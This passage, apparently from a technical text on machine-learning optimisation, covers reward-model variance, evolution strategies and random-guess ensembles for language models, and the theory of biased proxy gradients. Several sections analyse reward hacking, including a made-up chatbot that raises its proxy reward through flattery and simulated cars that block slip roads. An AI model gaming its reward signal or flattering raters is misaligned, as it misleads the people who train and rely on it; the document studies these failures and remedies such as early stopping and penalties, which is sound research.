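They also prove that a policy can improve arbitrarily more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one good output a much higher score than everything else, and the policy moves to that output quickly. The case is artificial, and the proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable number for every output. Still, it shows that accuracy alone can't predict how fast a policy will improve. The speed also depends on the policy, because a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's usual outputs may give nearly identical scores to another's.

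To test this on real language models, Razin and colleagues used a strong existing reward model as the gold reward, the trusted score that stands for the true objective in an experiment. They trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on several alternatives. One was the gold reward with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged, so its accuracy was 100 per cent and its variance 0.111. The others were ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's output pairs correctly but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. The squeezed reward raised the gold score much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an ordinary reward model even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself.

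That lead did not last. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the ordinary reward models and could fall. In a separate experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest proxy gain, meaning the rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the gold score. Across the first set of reward models, the gold score's rise after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues deliberately made flat, so the exact values matter little.

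The experiment suggests training the reward model on comparisons between the policy's own outputs. The reward model trained only on such pairs had twice the reward variance of the one trained only on other models' outputs (0.630 against 0.314). It was also more accurate on the policy's outputs, though less accurate on other models' outputs.

### Moving the randomness into the parameters

The policy gradient tries out different outputs from one model. Evolution strategies try out different models. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models, one update goes as follows:

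1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number to every parameter in each copy.
2. Run every copy on the training questions and record its average reward.
3. Subtract the mean of the 30 rewards and divide by their standard deviation, as GRPO does within a group.
4. Multiply each copy's random changes by its resulting score, average these over the copies, and add a fraction of the result to the original parameters.

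The method adds the changes from high-scoring copies to the model and subtracts the changes from low-scoring copies. It doesn't use backpropagation, so it doesn't have to keep the intermediate values in memory.

Evolution strategies work on rewards with jumps because they follow the average reward over many nearby parameter settings. Suppose a single parameter *w* earns a reward of 1 if it is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and its current value is 1. The reward's slope there is zero. But if the trainer makes many copies of *w* and adds a random number to each, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 15.9 per cent of the copies earn the reward. Moving *w* to 1.1 would raise this to 18.4 per cent, so the average does have a slope. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically no copy would reach 2 and the search would be stuck. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows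 and colleagues, 2025) derives the slope of the average with the same logarithm step as in the policy gradient, applied to the random changes instead of the outputs.

Estimating the gradient from random directions long looked hopeless for large models. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Between a random direction and the true gradient it is typically about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of parameters, because the random direction spreads its length evenly over *n* perpendicular directions, only one of which is the gradient's. With three billion parameters that is about 1/55,000, and combining 30 random directions raises it only to about 1/10,000. In *How to Guess a Gradient*, Singhal, Cheung and colleagues (2023) measured a cosine of 0.0003 in a small image network. A step along the random direction lowered the loss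 by about a millionth as much as a true gradient step, and they called such guesses impractical for networks with billions of parameters.

Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies mainly on Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target (from 2, 5 and 30, for example, it can make 70 as 2 × (30 + 5)). They used Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model solved 10.0 per cent of the problems before training, 32.5 per cent after the best GRPO run and 60.5 per cent after evolution strategies, with both methods using the same number of scored answers. The half-billion-parameter model started at 0.1 per cent and reached only 0.5 per cent with GRPO, but 14.4 per cent with evolution strategies. This fits the way GRPO learns by comparing answers within a group. If a policy almost never succeeds, most groups contain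 only failures and provide no training signal, whereas a random change to the parameters can produce a copy that succeeds more often.

It is much less certain that evolution strategies beat GRPO than that they work at all. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the same evolution code with a different GRPO implementation and reports GRPO slightly ahead on most tasks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, it reports 56.4 per cent for GRPO and 53.0 for evolution strategies, where Qiu and colleagues report 14.8 and 37.3. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports 27.5 per cent for GRPO with that model. GRPO's score varies so much across the three papers that differences in set-up clearly matter more than the choice between GRPO and evolution strategies.

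It is still unclear why 30 copies are enough. Qiu and colleagues mention one possible explanation, which is that adapting a pretrained model depends on only a few directions in its parameter space. If so, the cosine is misleading. A step that goes 10,000 times as far sideways as uphill is harmless if the sideways movement doesn't affect the reward, though that movement could still affect something the reward doesn't measure.

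Abdi and colleagues found this kind of damage. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to an everyday description. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95 per cent of the parameters practically unchanged, while evolution strategies changed nearly all of them.

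This result comes from one model and one test of older abilities, and the opposite pattern appears when researchers measure outputs instead of parameters. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which evolution strategies changed the model's output probabilities on the training task less than reinforcement learning did. The two findings are compatible, because large parameter changes may barely affect behaviour on the training task and still damage other abilities. A trainer who uses evolution strategies should therefore test abilities unrelated to the reward, and stop training once the reward levels off.

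Hayes and colleagues also report that evolution strategies have an advantage when a user can try many answers and check each one. On grade-school maths problems, GRPO-style training was usually at least as good for a single attempt, but models trained with evolution strategies solved more problems when given more than about two attempts at each. With enough attempts, some of the original models solved more problems than their reinforcement-trained versions, which suggests that reinforcement training had made some correct answers too rare to turn up. Several of these researchers also developed the method, and nobody outside their group appears to have repeated the comparison.

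Thirty copies are not enough to train a language model from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small one that calculates only in whole numbers, which suits a method that needs no slopes. This took very large populations, the largest of which had 1,048,576 members. Something about a pretrained model makes the search far easier.

### Guessing once and taking a vote

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) removes the repeated steps. Its method, RandOpt, makes thousands of randomly altered copies of a pretrained model, scores each on about 200 training questions and keeps the best 50. To answer a new question, it runs all 50 and takes the most common answer. No copy depends on any other, so a large enough cluster can test them all at once. With 2,000 copies on 200 processors, the search took 3.2 minutes.

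Gan and Isola used 5,000 guesses in their main Countdown run, on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Zhang and colleagues list RandOpt's accuracy on that model as 85.0 per cent, against 69.0 for PPO, 68.5 for GRPO and 64.8 for the original model. That comparison is uneven because PPO and GRPO gave only one answer per question, while RandOpt voted over 50. When Gan and Isola let PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies vote over 50 answers too, all three reached about 79 per cent. Across tasks in mathematics, code, writing and chemistry, RandOpt mostly matched or beat the other methods for the same amount of training computation.

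Such guesses succeed because good settings are common near a large pretrained model. Gan and Isola randomly altered Qwen-2.5 models 500 times and counted how many copies did at least as well as the original. For the half-billion-parameter model, none did on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 8 per cent did on Countdown. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 64 per cent did on GSM8K and 60 per cent on Countdown. They suggest that this may partly explain why training on random rewards sometimes raises scores. Copies that improved on one task tended to get worse at others, so the original model appears to be a compromise between tasks, with more specialised models near it.

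In a toy experiment that hints at the cause, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, then altered it at random 1,000 times. When the training covered many kinds of curve, the altered copies produced a wide variety of continuations, some close to the test curve. Without training, the alterations made almost no difference. When the training covered only straight lines, the network already predicted the straight test line almost perfectly, which left nothing to gain. Variety in the training data seems to matter, though nobody has shown that the same explanation holds for language models.

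The method takes a lot of compute to use, since every question needs 50 runs of the model. Taking only the best copy avoids this but can lose nearly all the benefit. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, Zhang and colleagues report 10.0 per cent for the original, 10.4 for the best single copy and 58.4 for the vote. A vote can do this because copies that are right give the same answer, while wrong answers vary. The best copy may just have been lucky. If all 5,000 copies had a true accuracy of 10 per cent, the top scorer on 200 questions would still get about 18 per cent. Olmo 3 did gain from a single copy, however, going from 64.8 to 74.4 per cent.

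Two methods recover most of the benefit in a single model. Gan and Isola trained one model on the ensemble's answers, which raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 79.8 to 84.3 per cent, compared with 87.1 for the vote. This takes little computation but uses gradient descent again. Zhang and colleagues combined 500 altered copies into one update without gradients and recovered more than half of the vote's gain on average. Simply averaging the copies was unreliable, because the successful ones had a reproducible average direction in only 10 of the 25 combinations of model and task they examined.

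Part of the gain also comes from better formatting. On GSM8K, Gan and Isola's strict checker marked a correct number wrong if it wasn't in the required format. Their 3-billion-parameter ensemble got 86.7 per cent of the questions right. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and only 12.3 from questions that it had answered incorrectly. A large part of GRPO's gains also came from formatting.

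The method fails without a good starting point. It did nothing for GPT-2, an early language model with about 0.1 billion parameters, and little for the half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its results stayed near zero on untrained networks of every size. Its gains also levelled off as the number of guesses grew, so a skill far from anything the model can already do probably still needs a step-by-step search.

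### When enumeration is enough

These results are consistent with the earlier argument against enumeration. The number of guesses a blind search needs depends on how common good settings are, and the number of parameters matters only if it changes how common they are. If a fraction δ of the settings are good enough, about 3/δ random guesses give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. For Simon's safe, δ is 1 in 10^20. For 5,000 guesses to give the same chance, δ has to be at least about 1 in 1,700. Near a large pretrained model, δ is far higher than that for some tasks, but gradient descent took a very large number of steps to reach that model, so guessing replaces only the last short part of the search.

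A trainer can estimate δ with little compute by testing a hundred random alterations on questions not used for selection. If several clearly help, guessing may be enough. If none does, 5,000 guesses may still find one that helps, but a method that builds on each small improvement is more likely to work. The evidence for this advice comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on short problems with a single checkable answer.

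| Situation | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The loss changes smoothly with the parameters | Gradient descent with backpropagation | Needs memory for intermediate values |
| There are only a few settings to choose from | Test them all | The number of tests multiplies with each added choice |
| The reward is pass or fail, and the policy succeeds on roughly 10 to 90 per cent of attempts | GRPO or another policy gradient method | Can make some correct answers rarer |
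| Nearly every attempt fails | Training on worked solutions or easier problems, then GRPO | Somebody has to supply the solutions or problems |
| A reward model gives the policy's usual outputs almost equal scores | A reward model trained on comparisons of those outputs | Needs new comparisons and may be less accurate on other outputs |
| The model or the reward has no usable slope, or memory is too small for backpropagation | Evolution strategies | May damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure |
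| The model is large and pretrained, answers are short, and many processors are free | Random guesses with a vote | Needs about 50 runs of the model per question |

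## How much error in the signal a search can bear

If even one of the ten clicks is false, Simon's burglar can't open the door. Gradient descent tolerates more error because each step only has to go downhill, not in the best direction, and even a badly wrong gradient often leads downhill. How much error it tolerates depends mostly on whether the error changes from step to step or stays the same.

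### The angle between two gradients

Let F be the true loss, which measures the true objective and which the trainer usually can't compute, and let P be the proxy loss. At the current parameters *x*, F has gradient *g* and P has gradient *p*. The trainer steps against *p*. If *L* bounds the curvature of F, the argument behind the descent inequality now gives:

F(x − ηp) ≤ F(x) − η g·p + Lη²|p|²/2

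The inner product *g*·*p* is the sum of the products of the two slopes for each parameter. The last term shrinks with the square of the step size, so for a small enough step the middle term determines whether the true loss rises or falls. To first order, the true loss falls exactly when *g*·*p* is positive. Since *g*·*p* = |*g*||*p*| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients, this happens when θ is under 90 degrees.

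This leaves room for a lot of error. Suppose all the slopes are the same size and the proxy has the wrong sign for 40 per cent of the parameters. The other 60 per cent outweigh them, so a small step still lowers the true loss. The cosine between the proxy gradient and the true gradient is 0.2, which is an angle of about 78 degrees. The random directions in evolution strategies had a cosine of about 1/10,000 with the gradient, an angle of 89.99 degrees.

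However, a wide angle slows the search. With the best step size, the guaranteed fall in loss is cos²θ times what the true gradient would give, or a quarter as much at 60 degrees and about 1/3,300 as much at 89. The longest safe step also shrinks as the angle widens, so a step size that was safe early in training can be too long later.

The condition also applies only at the current point. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) give an example with one parameter, θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and a helper loss of θ². At θ = −20 both slopes are negative, so lowering the helper loss also lowers the main loss. At θ = 5 the slopes are −10 for the main loss and +10 for the helper, so a small step that lowers the helper loss raises the main loss. They propose using the helper's gradient only when its inner product with the main gradient isn't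 negative, and prove that the search then still converges on the main loss if the steps are small enough.

One experiment trained an image classifier on a main class and an unrelated second class. The rule eventually brought accuracy back to the level reached by training on the main class alone, but it didn't start to block the second task until around step 15,000, possibly because small batches give noisy estimates of the cosine. A bigger obstacle is that the rule needs the main gradient, and a trainer who could compute the gradient of the true objective would not need a proxy.

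Two recent methods are meant to work without it. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats reward hacking (behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the signal) as drift away from a trusted path of learning, and projects each update back onto that path. The quality of the trusted path limits how well this can work. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients, which steers the search away from sharp peaks in the proxy, where, under some assumptions, the proxy is inaccurate.

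### Random error

Take the loss ½*x*², whose slope is *x*, and suppose each measurement of the slope contains a fresh random error *n* with mean 0 and variance σ². A step changes *x* to (1 − η)*x* − η*n*. If the position has variance *v* before the step, it has variance (1 − η)²*v* + η²σ² afterwards. The two are equal when:

v = ησ²/(2 − η)

The search therefore keeps jittering around the minimum, and smaller steps shrink the jitter. Suppose σ is 10 and the search starts at *x* = 10, where the typical error is as large as the slope. By the time the search reaches *x* = 1, a measured slope has the wrong sign 46 per cent of the time (if the errors follow a bell curve). Even so, a step size of 0.1 keeps the search typically within 2.3 of the minimum, and 0.01 keeps it within 0.7. The smaller step size is slower, taking 459 steps to bring the average position from 10 down to 0.1, compared with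 44 for the larger.

Robbins and Monro's shrinking steps avoid this choice. Their conditions, where η_t is the size of step *t*, are:

Σ η_t = ∞ and Σ η_t² < ∞

The first condition lets the search cover any distance. The second limits the total effect of the errors, because each one adds variance in proportion to η_t². Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. With these step sizes on this loss, *x* after *t* steps is exactly minus the average of the *t* errors, with variance σ²/*t*. If σ = 10, the typical distance from the minimum after ten thousand steps is 0.1.

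A constant step size fails the second condition, and the step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fail the first. These steps multiply *x* by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. The product of these fractions is 1/2, so a search that starts at 10 never gets below 5, even without errors.

Training on small random batches works for the same reason. The loss is an average over all the training examples, so its gradient is the average of their gradients. A random batch gives the right gradient on average, and its errors are independent of those in other batches. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ², the average over a batch of *B* examples has variance σ²/*B*. A batch of 1,000 from a dataset of a million takes a thousandth of the computation of a full gradient, and its typical error is about 3 per cent of σ. Making the batch 100 times larger would reduce the error only tenfold, so using the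 extra computation to take more steps often helps more.

The batches have to be random, though. If every batch for the rent model came from one expensive city, the errors would all push the same way, and averaging wouldn't remove them.

A rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button adds random error, while one who prefers long answers adds systematic error, because the preference depends on a property of the output. Random error can turn into systematic error when a reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The wrong clicks shape the model's parameters, and it will repeat the resulting mistakes for as long as the policy trains on it.

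More comparisons reduce this kind of error. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased but Consistent Gradient Estimators* (2018) shows that a search can converge using gradient estimates that are slightly off on average, at rates similar to those for unbiased estimates, if the estimates approach the true gradient as the sample grows. More data may help reward models only a little. In the theory of *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the most that a policy can gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If all the raters like long answers, the reward model only learns that preference more exactly from more of their comparisons.

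### Systematic error

Let the true loss be half the squared distance to (0, 0) and the proxy loss half the squared distance to (0, 12). The search starts at (10, 0) and descends the proxy loss with a step size of 0.1. At a point (*x*, *y*), the true gradient is (*x*, *y*) and the proxy gradient is (*x*, *y* − 12), so the error is (0, −12) everywhere.

| Step | Position | Proxy loss | True loss | Angle between gradients |
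|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | 122 | 50 | 50° |
| 5 | (5.90, 4.91) | 42.5 | 29.5 | 90° |
| 10 | (3.49, 7.82) | 14.8 | 36.6 | 116° |
| 17 | (1.67, 10.00) | 3.4 | 51.4 | 131° |
| 30 | (0.42, 11.49) | 0.2 | 66.1 | 138° |
| Limit | (0, 12) | 0 | 72 | – |

The true loss falls for five steps, then rises, and from step 17 it is higher than at the start. The proxy loss falls by 19 per cent at every step, so it doesn't show when the true loss starts to rise.

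The inner product does mark it. Each step leaves nine tenths of the distance to the proxy's target, so after *t* steps the fraction left is *q* = 0.9^*t* and the position is (10*q*, 12(1 − *q*)). Putting this into the formulas gives:

true loss = 122q² − 144q + 72

g·p = q(244q − 144)

The true loss is lowest at *q* = 144/244, or 0.59, where the inner product also changes sign. The search moves in a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 12). It gets closer to the true target until its path is at right angles to the line from the target, and then it moves away. At step 5 the inner product is still just above zero, but the angle is 89.96 degrees, so a step size of 0.1 is too large to reduce the true loss.

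Smaller steps slow the search but don't change its path. With a step size of 0.01, the true loss reaches its lowest value at about step 52 instead of step 5 and passes 50 at step 171 instead of step 17, but the lowest value is still 29.5 and the limit is still 72. A step schedule that meets the Robbins-Monro conditions also ends at (0, 12). The schedule 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on, which was useless before, does well here, but only by luck. It stops halfway along the line, where the true loss is 30.5, and a trainer who sees only the proxy loss has no reason to stop there.

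The harm a proxy does also depends on where the search starts. From (30, 0), following the same proxy all the way lowers the true loss from 450 to 72, and stopping at the best moment would have lowered it only slightly further, to 62. Full optimisation raises the true loss only if the proxy's target is farther from the true target than the starting point is. A proxy that improves a poor model can therefore make a good one worse.

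### When a biased search still converges

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, prove general versions of these results. They write each measured gradient as the true gradient plus a bias *b* (the systematic error) plus random noise, and assume that the bias has a limited size:

|b|² ≤ m|g|² + ζ²

Here *m* is a number below 1. The first term allows an error proportional to the true gradient, and the second allows a fixed error however small the true gradient becomes.

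If only the first term is present, the search still reaches a point where the true gradient is zero, because an error shorter than the gradient can't turn it by 90 degrees. Every small step therefore helps on average, and the error only slows the search. In compression, for example, computers that share the work of training send each other only the largest slopes to save time. Ajalloeian and Stich kept 1 per cent of the slopes while training an image network, which allows *m* to be as high as 0.99. Training was slower, but the network reached the same error as with full gradients.

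The fixed term is what does lasting damage. Suppose that |*g*|² is always at least 2μ times the height above the minimum, so the slope can fade only near the bottom. Then, after many steps, the expected true loss is above its minimum by at most:

ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) + ηLσ²/(2μ(1 − m))

Only the second term, which comes from the noise, contains the step size. In the two-target example, ζ² is 144, μ is 1, and *m* and σ are 0, so the bound is 72, which is exactly where the search ends up.

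An error of fixed size does little harm while the true gradient is large, but it matters more as the model improves and the true gradient shrinks. The theorem guarantees progress only while the true gradient is longer than the error, though progress is possible even when it isn't. In the two-target example, the error was longer from the start (12 against 10), but it was at right angles to the true gradient, and the first five steps still helped.

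All of this depends on the assumption about the slope. Ajalloeian and Stich also consider a loss that is a bowl between −1 and 1 and equal to |*x*| outside it. If every measured slope is too low by 2, then to the right of the bowl the measured slope is −1 instead of 1, and the search moves right for ever, whatever the step size. If the search starts at −10, its true loss falls from 10 to about 0.5 as it crosses the bowl, and then rises without limit.

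A trainer would also need to know ζ, but measuring the error in a gradient requires the true gradient. A single ζ for every parameter setting is also a strong assumption, because a reward model's errors can grow as the policy changes.

### Proxies that are safe for every policy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Raising such a proxy can never lower the true reward, however far the search goes.

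The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the robot picks a set of rooms to clean, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Small changes in the true rewards matter too. If they are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable. If the kitchen's true reward is 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

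Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random, as a language model does. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is an example. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the policies include all those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The simplest version of the proof supposes that the proxy and the true reward never disagree, and so share a best policy and a worst one. We can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin once at the start to choose between them. If a third policy has the same true reward as a mix with 60 per cent of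 the best policy, but the same proxy reward as a mix with 40 per cent, then the 50 per cent mix has a lower true reward than the third policy and a higher proxy reward, so the two rewards disagree. To avoid this, every policy must match the same mix on both rewards, which makes the rankings identical. A longer proof covers policies that make a new random choice at every step.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always a safe proxy that isn't just a copy of the true ranking.

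The theorem is strong, but its definition of hackable is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it disagrees with the true reward about which of any two policies is better, even if the difference is tiny and no search would ever move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. The theorem rules out a proxy that is safe under unlimited optimisation, but whether a particular search goes wrong with a particular proxy depends on the path the search takes.

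### Why the true reward turns down

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the informal rule that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why a proxy that helps at first can become harmful.

They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in space, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so it increases in one fixed direction. In the two-target example, the angle between the gradients changed because the losses were curved. Here the angle between the two rewards stays the same, so if it is under 90 degrees, following the proxy should help at least until the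 search hits a face of the solid and has to turn.

In a made-up example, a chatbot's behaviour has two features, flattery *s* and helpfulness *h*. Both start at 0, and helpfulness can't go above 1 or flattery above 3. The true reward is 2*h* − *s*, but raters enjoy flattery, so the proxy reward is 2*h* + *s*. The angle between the two rewards' gradients is 53 degrees. Training on the proxy raises *h* twice as fast as *s* until *h* reaches its limit, at *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, where the true reward has risen from 0 to 1.5. After that, only more flattery can raise the proxy. Training now moves at 117 degrees to the true reward's gradient, so the true reward falls to −1 by the time *s* reaches 3, while the proxy reward climbs from 2.5 to 5.

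Each turn also makes the proxy harder to raise. Before the limit, the chatbot's proxy reward rises by 2.24 per unit of distance, and afterwards by only 1. Karwowski and colleagues turn this slowdown into a rule for stopping. Suppose the trainer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. If the search moves at an angle φ to the proxy, it may be moving at up to φ + θ from the true reward, and it is safe only while that sum is below 90 degrees. The proxy's rise per unit of distance equals the length of its reward vector times cos φ, so the rule is to stop when:

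rise in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

The length counts only directions in which policies can differ. For the chatbot, the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24, or 1.79. The first stretch of the path is above this threshold and the second is below it, so the rule stops training at the limit on helpfulness, which is the best point on the path.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the problem is by generating small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with random pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the environments and rewards, so it doesn't predict how often this happens in real training, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often doesn't cause this fall. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of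 the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even if most would keep rising.

The rule depends on θ, and if the real angle is larger than the trainer believes, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. Estimating θ requires some trusted measurements of the true reward, such as expert judgements. The rule also needs the frequencies of actions in every situation, which the trainer can compute in a small grid but has to estimate from samples in anything large.

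### Whether an early correlation lasts

Trainers often justify a proxy by showing that it correlates with what they want on the current model's outputs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out what such a correlation guarantees. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, the one in use before training on the proxy. Measure each reward's rise in standard deviations under the base policy. Then:

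true rise ≥ (1/r) × (proxy rise − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. For a model that gives single answers, it is the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. It becomes very large when training makes a rare output common.

The stopping rule has the same geometry. The correlation r is the cosine of an angle, and √(1 − r²) is the sine of that angle. The true reward must have risen if the proxy's rise, divided by the distance √χ², is greater than that sine. But Laidlaw and colleagues measure the whole distance from the base policy, while the stopping rule uses the latest step.

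A correlation at the start therefore guarantees very little on its own. For example, a policy's ordinary outputs might get identical proxy and true rewards, with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no score above 5, while one output in 10,000 exploits a flaw and gets a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −10. The correlation between the two rewards would be 0.98. A trainer who checked 1,000 outputs would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones and finding a perfect correlation. But the policy with the highest proxy reward would produce the bad output every time. The true reward would fall by 9.95 standard deviations, close to the theorem's limit of 10.05.

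Laidlaw and colleagues tested five cases, including simulated traffic, insulin doses for simulated patients and a language model. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward below the base policy's. In the traffic simulation, the true reward depended on journey times and the proxy was average speed. The trained cars blocked the slip roads, which let motorway traffic flow freely, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. The five cases don't show how often this happens, because most were already known examples of reward hacking.

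The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for distance from the base policy. With the best type and strength of penalty, the true reward ended above the base policy's in all five cases. However, Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best strength using the true reward, which a trainer with only the proxy can't do.

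## Choosing a loss and training data to stand in for the goal

Even with perfectly labelled photographs, a classifier is trained to optimize a proxy for its goal. The goal is to label new photographs correctly, and the natural measure is accuracy, the share it gets right. But gradient descent can't raise accuracy directly, because accuracy has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The classifier answers with whichever label has the highest probability. Suppose it must choose between "cat" and "dog", and a small parameter change raises the probability of "cat" for a photograph of a cat from 0.40 to 0.41. The classifier still answers "dog", so its accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy jumps at the few parameter settings where an answer flips, so it has no usable slope there either.

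Trainers therefore lower the cross-entropy instead. For one example, it is:

loss = −ln p

Here *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is 0 if *p* is 1, 0.69 if *p* is 0.5 and 4.61 if *p* is 0.01. For the cat, the loss falls from 0.916 to 0.892, which gives the search a direction even though the answer is still wrong. Language models use the same loss, with the next token (a word or part of a word) in the recorded text as the label.

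The trainer could also get a slope by letting the classifier pick its answers at random according to its probabilities, as a policy does. Its expected accuracy would then be the average of *p*, which changes smoothly. But if *p* follows a logistic curve, its slope is *p*(1 − *p*), while the slope of the cross-entropy has size 1 − *p*. For a badly misclassified photograph with *p* = 0.001, these are about 0.001 and 0.999, so the cross-entropy slope is about a thousand times as large. This is possible because the label identifies the right answer, whereas a fail mark only rules out the answer that the model tried. Wrong labels also produce large slopes. If the classifier is 99.9 per cent sure that a photograph of a cat shows a cat, but somebody has labelled it "dog", the loss on that photograph is 6.9.

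### When a lower loss means fewer errors

Cross-entropy and accuracy can rank the same two models differently. Suppose both models classify the same two photographs, choosing between two labels for each. The first model assigns a probability of 0.49 to each correct label, so its mean cross-entropy is 0.71 and both its answers are wrong. The second assigns the correct labels probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01, so its mean cross-entropy is 2.56, but one of its answers is right.

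If the model is flexible enough, though, minimising the cross-entropy provably minimises the error rate. Suppose that of all the photographs that look exactly like a certain blurred one, a fraction *q* show cats, and the model gives "cat" a probability of *p*. The average loss on these photographs is:

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A model with the lowest possible cross-entropy on every input therefore gives the true probabilities, and no classifier can do better than to choose the more probable label each time. (The error rate may still be above zero, because some photographs are ambiguous.)

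A model close to the minimum also has a guarantee:

excess error rate ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

The excess error rate and the excess loss are each measured from the lowest possible value over all future cases. The model's answer is worse than the best one only if *p* and *q* lie on opposite sides of one half. The extra error rate on that input is then |2*q* − 1|, and the loss is at least (2*q* − 1)²/2 above its minimum. The guarantee is loose. An excess loss of 0.02 allows up to 20 percentage points of extra errors, and limiting them to 2 points requires reducing the excess loss to 0.0002.

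The guarantee can fail when the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. Suppose a spam filter has one parameter, *w*, and computes the probability that an email is spam by applying the logistic function to *w* × *x*, where *x* is a measured feature of the email. All six training emails are spam. Five have *x* = 1 and one has *x* = −10. Any positive *w* classifies five of the six correctly. But the cross-entropy is lowest when *w* is about −0.10, which gives the unusual email a spam probability of 0.74 and the other five 0.47, so the filter gets those five wrong. The extreme email outweighs the rest because a positive *w* would make the filter confidently wrong about it.

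### From the training examples to new ones

Large networks are flexible enough to fit almost any set of training examples, and those examples are themselves a proxy for the cases the model will meet later. If somebody picks a parameter setting without looking at the data, its average loss on a random sample is a fair estimate of its loss on new cases. The training loss of a trained model is not, because training selects a setting that fits these particular examples, including their accidental patterns. A model overfits when its training loss keeps falling but its loss on new cases rises. An extreme example is a lookup table of every training photograph and its label, which has perfect training accuracy but can only guess on new photographs.

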